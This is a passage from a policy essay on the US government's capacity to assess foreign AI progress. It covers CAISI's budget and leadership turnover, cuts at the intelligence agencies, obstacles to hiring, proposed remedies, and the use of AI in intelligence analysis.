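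The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources gave another reason, a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

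Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it spends up to twice as much per person. Some of the difference probably goes on computing, a large cost for any office that tests models, so extra money for CAISI would pay for fewer new analysts than the funding gap suggests.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration was planning to move three of the office's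 senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer reports that publication stopped in June, but CAISI published findings on two Chinese models in July, so the order either came later or did not at first cover foreign models. If CAISI is still testing Chinese models in private, officials can use the results, but outside researchers, who found weaknesses in its earlier results, can no longer check them.

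Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings. An administration promoting American AI might prefer not to publish a result like CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more money and attention.

### Cuts at the intelligence agencies

ODNI, which sets priorities and coordinates the other agencies, shrank from nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 to about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut nearly half of the staff. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff* reported that the plan would eliminate teams that followed foreign influence, weapons of mass destruction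 and cyberattacks.

Gabbard left in June 2026. The acting director, Bill Pulte, then announced a fourth round of layoffs, according to MeriTalk. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees saw room for "responsible reductions" but warned that more large cuts could jeopardise ODNI's mission. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Pulte nor the White House had publicly explained the latest cuts.

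In 2025, the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA jobs over several years. Marcus notes in *Trump to eliminate 1,200 CIA positions* that the agency does not disclose the size of its workforce, so outsiders cannot tell what share this is. According to LBC, several hundred of the cuts would come from staff who had already chosen early retirement, and some of the rest from reduced hiring. The NSA planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs, and The Record expected similar reductions at the agencies that handle military intelligence and satellites.

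These figures don't measure how many analysts of foreign AI the government has lost. An agency can shrink and still add people to a subject it favours, as the CIA may have done after its deputy director admitted neglecting technology. Many ODNI employees are also on loan from other agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more people returned to their home agencies than lost their jobs in the July cuts, and an analyst who returns to the CIA can keep studying Chinese laboratories there.

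Such transfers may still weaken ODNI's work of combining what the agencies know, which American intelligence did badly before the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Early retirement and reduced hiring avoid firings, but they tend to remove experienced analysts and keep out recent graduates, who are more likely to have studied machine learning.

In October 2026 President Trump gave the current director, Jay Clayton, a second job as the administration's "AI czar", coordinating efforts to keep the United States ahead. He therefore oversees the agencies that judge how close China is and also leads the policy that their judgement could justify or undermine. General Groves had a similar dual role during the Second World War. Clayton's position should make it easier to get AI intelligence to the people who make AI policy, which officials found hard before DeepSeek. But analysts may hesitate to tell him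 that a rival is further behind, or closer, than his policy assumes.

### Why hiring is hard

Most federal employees cannot earn a salary above $195,200. Bonuses can raise their total pay to at most $250,600, the top of the scale for senior political appointees. An engineer on the maximum salary who received the ordinary maximum bonus of 25 per cent would make $244,000. The government's personnel office can approve a bonus of 50 per cent, but the overall limit would leave the engineer only $6,600 more. The office can lift the limit for posts it considers critical. Mahmood compares these figures with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies.

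The comparison is a little misleading for intelligence work, because an analyst who follows DeepSeek has to understand its papers and notice implausible claims, which is easier than inventing the methods. Many people with a good master's degree could learn to do this, and they earn much less than a senior engineer at OpenAI. CAISI has also hired well despite the limits. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle to keeping such people for ten years than to hiring them for two.

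Rules on shareholdings may deter the best candidates more than low salaries do. Employees of AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares or options. Federal rules stop officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a recruit may have to sell most of these holdings before starting. Someone who expects the company's value to double would expect to lose far more by selling than by accepting a government salary.

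Hiring is also slow. According to the Institute for Law & AI, even the government's faster procedures usually take three to six months. A clearance for the most sensitive intelligence can take another six months to more than a year. If one step has to finish before the next begins, an agency that chose someone in January might not be able to show them a secret report on a Chinese laboratory until the following winter. By then, the laboratory would probably have replaced its best model at least once. The institute adds that the rules on past drug use deter some candidates, especially in Silicon Valley.

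People who know both AI and Chinese are scarcer still, at least among those who can get a clearance. According to Mahmood's testimony, about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and most of them are probably Chinese nationals. Only American citizens can hold the necessary clearances. Mahmood also treats these researchers as a security risk, because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work.

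The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill could make the language problem worse. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 303 would repeal the law behind the agencies' Foreign Languages Program and the law that created their Innovation Unit. The committee gives no reason for either repeal. The agencies could still teach languages, but they would have one less obligation to do so.

### What each remedy would fix

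Most of the proposals deal with only one or two of these obstacles, and few come with a public cost.

| Proposal | What it would help with | What it would leave unsolved | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special hiring authority | Pay limits and slow hiring | Clearances and shareholdings | No total |
| Part-time reservists | Reluctance to leave a company | Conflicts of interest | $100 million for a Pentagon programme |
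| Fellowships at companies | Cleared analysts' knowledge of AI | Too few analysts | None given |
| Surge teams | Speed in a crisis | Routine monitoring | None given |
| Techno-economic intelligence centre | Unclear responsibility | Too few analysts | None given |
| Open-source institution | Clearances, and neglect of Chinese public sources | Anything laboratories keep secret | None given |
| Easier contact with companies | Analysts' distance from current research | Companies' own interests | Probably small |

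**Special hiring authority.** Mahmood suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and recruitment rules, as the Pentagon can already do for some specialists. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at senior executive rates, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. If that means the usual executive scale, they would earn about half the industry median. The draft Great American AI Act would go further and let CAISI exceed the traditional limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Fifteen people would be a large addition to an office of 20 to 30, but they would not necessarily work on China.

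**Full-time and part-time recruits from industry.** The administration has started the U.S. Tech Force, a programme that aims to place 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that plenty of technical people would accept government pay for a short period, though it is unclear how many of them know much about frontier AI. Mahmood proposes that Congress spend $50 million, or $50,000 per fellow, to cover a third of the fellows' salaries. The plan is for teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies, so a typical team would be bigger than CAISI.

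Mahmood also wants a reserve of people who would keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. He would start with $100 million for the Pentagon to cover pay and clearances. Reservists would bring knowledge only weeks old, which permanent employees are unlikely to have.

Reservists would have severe conflicts of interest, however. Suppose an engineer with shares in an American AI company helps to assess how close Moonshot is to catching up. A finding that Moonshot is close could support tighter export controls or looser regulation at home, and either might raise the share price. The engineer would also see secret information about a competitor. Barring reservists from anything that affects their employers would solve this, but it would keep them from working on most questions about frontier AI. It might be better to ask them narrow technical questions, such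 as whether a claimed training method could work, and have permanent staff write the conclusions.

**Fellowships at companies.** Section 605 of the Senate bill would send intelligence officers to technology companies and then return them to their agencies. This seems the most promising answer to the shortage of people who know both AI and Chinese, because the agencies already employ cleared analysts who read Chinese. In a year at an AI company, such an analyst would probably make more progress in machine learning than an engineer could make in Chinese. But the analyst's office would be short a China specialist for that year, and the company might offer the analyst double the pay to stay. An agency could require fellows to come back for a minimum period.

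**Surge teams.** The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve of experts whom the government would vet and train in advance, then call up within days. Existing procedures do not allow this. One procedure lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits but not from companies. Another covers company employees but bars them from work that regular staff already do. The institute also suggests paying outside experts a retainer so that they are available at short notice.

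The institute designed its proposal for emergencies such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. In January 2025, a surge team could have told the White House within a day or two what DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure did and did not cover. But the team would not have been reading DeepSeek's papers in May 2024, when a warning would have been more useful. Companies might also refuse to release their experts in a crisis because the companies would need them too.

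The Cipher Brief essay on DeepSeek proposes enlarging ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology into a techno-economic intelligence centre with authority to write all-source analysis, plan collection and deal with companies. One office would then be clearly responsible for noticing the next company like DeepSeek. The essay also recommends that the National Intelligence Council regularly publish an assessment of which new technologies will matter.

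The centre would need staff, however, and ODNI has become much smaller since the essay appeared. If the CIA and NSA lent the centre their few AI specialists, the government would have no more specialists than before. The specialists might work better together, but they would be further from the officers who recruit sources and intercept messages.

**An open-source institution.** CSET's researchers want a national centre to read foreign science. Because the material is public, the centre's staff would not need clearances, and it could hire Chinese-born researchers who are not American citizens. It could also publish its work so outside experts could find mistakes. A team of 50 would cost about $10 million a year, assuming $200,000 per person including overheads. But the centre would miss evidence that is not public. During the missile gap, Soviet leaders' public statements were more misleading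 than satellite photographs. The centre would be least useful for studying a laboratory that had stopped publishing.

**Easier contact with companies.** The Cipher Brief essay says intelligence analysts must go through burdensome reviews before contacting experts in American industry, because their agencies treat the contact as foreign intelligence collection. It recommends looser rules and regular, mostly unclassified conversations. These changes would cost little and could begin quickly. Some review is still sensible, since Americans have good reason not to want spy agencies questioning them without oversight. Analysts should also speak to several companies, because each has commercial interests and may be wrong, as OpenAI was about who would catch up with it first.

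Section 604 of the Senate bill could also make it harder to get outside help from non-profit organisations. It would stop ODNI from using its management account to fund analytic collaboration by those that take money from foreign governments other than America's closest intelligence allies. That would reduce the risk of foreign influence, but it could also exclude a research group with good China specialists because it had accepted a grant from the Japanese or German government.

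The fellowships and the open-source institution together look like the best value for assessing foreign AI. They use analysts the agencies already have and researchers they cannot give security clearances, two groups the other proposals mostly leave out. Higher pay would help more with testing models, because that work requires rare engineering skills.

### Could AI replace the missing analysts?

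In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Semafor did not give the report's subject, who read it or whether it was accurate. The report could have been a summary of the day's foreign news or an estimate of a secret Chinese training run, and the estimate would be a much greater achievement.

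AI can already ease some of the shortages. A machine-learning specialist who knows no Chinese can have a model translate every interview, job advertisement and tender that a laboratory publishes and flag anything new. DeepSeek wrote its main technical papers in English, but its founder's most revealing interviews were in Chinese. In 1960 the CIA had too few missile analysts to work systematically through the material it held. A team of that size with good AI tools could at least search all of it.

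Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* recommended AI tools partly to make up for the analysts who had left under the administration's buyouts. It argued that people should still handle context and strategic judgement, and that agencies must understand how a model reaches its conclusions before relying on them. AI has improved a great deal since then, and a fixed list of tasks that only people can do would soon be out of date. A model can produce a hundred pages in the time an experienced analyst needs to check one. Every draft still needs checking, whether a person or a model wrote it, because an official may use it to decide on export controls or more drastic action.

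The errors may also be harder to notice. When five analysts reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, but that evidence is much weaker if they all used the same model. Using AI to assess foreign AI is particularly awkward because the best models come from American companies that compete with Chinese companies. No public evidence shows that these models misjudge their makers' rivals. An agency could test for this by giving the same material, with the laboratories' names removed, to models from several companies.

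Some of the missing information is not in any file that a model could read. If a Chinese laboratory keeps its best system to itself, the agencies need an informant, an intercepted message or access to the laboratory's network to learn about it. AI may help them find the right person to approach or network to enter. Persuading a frightened engineer to talk still seems to require a person, as it did when Pasechnik walked into the British embassy.

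The agencies also need computers that can safely run AI on secret material. According to Mahmood's March paper, the US military command for the Middle East obtained 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025, enough to fill three and a half ordinary AI servers. The command's chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the Defense Department had as much computing power on classified networks. The CIA may have much more, but its capacity is not public. Mahmood wants Congress to order secure data centres with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months, but gives no cost. Until such centres exist, AI will be easiest to use on public sources, where the shortage of cleared analysts matters least.
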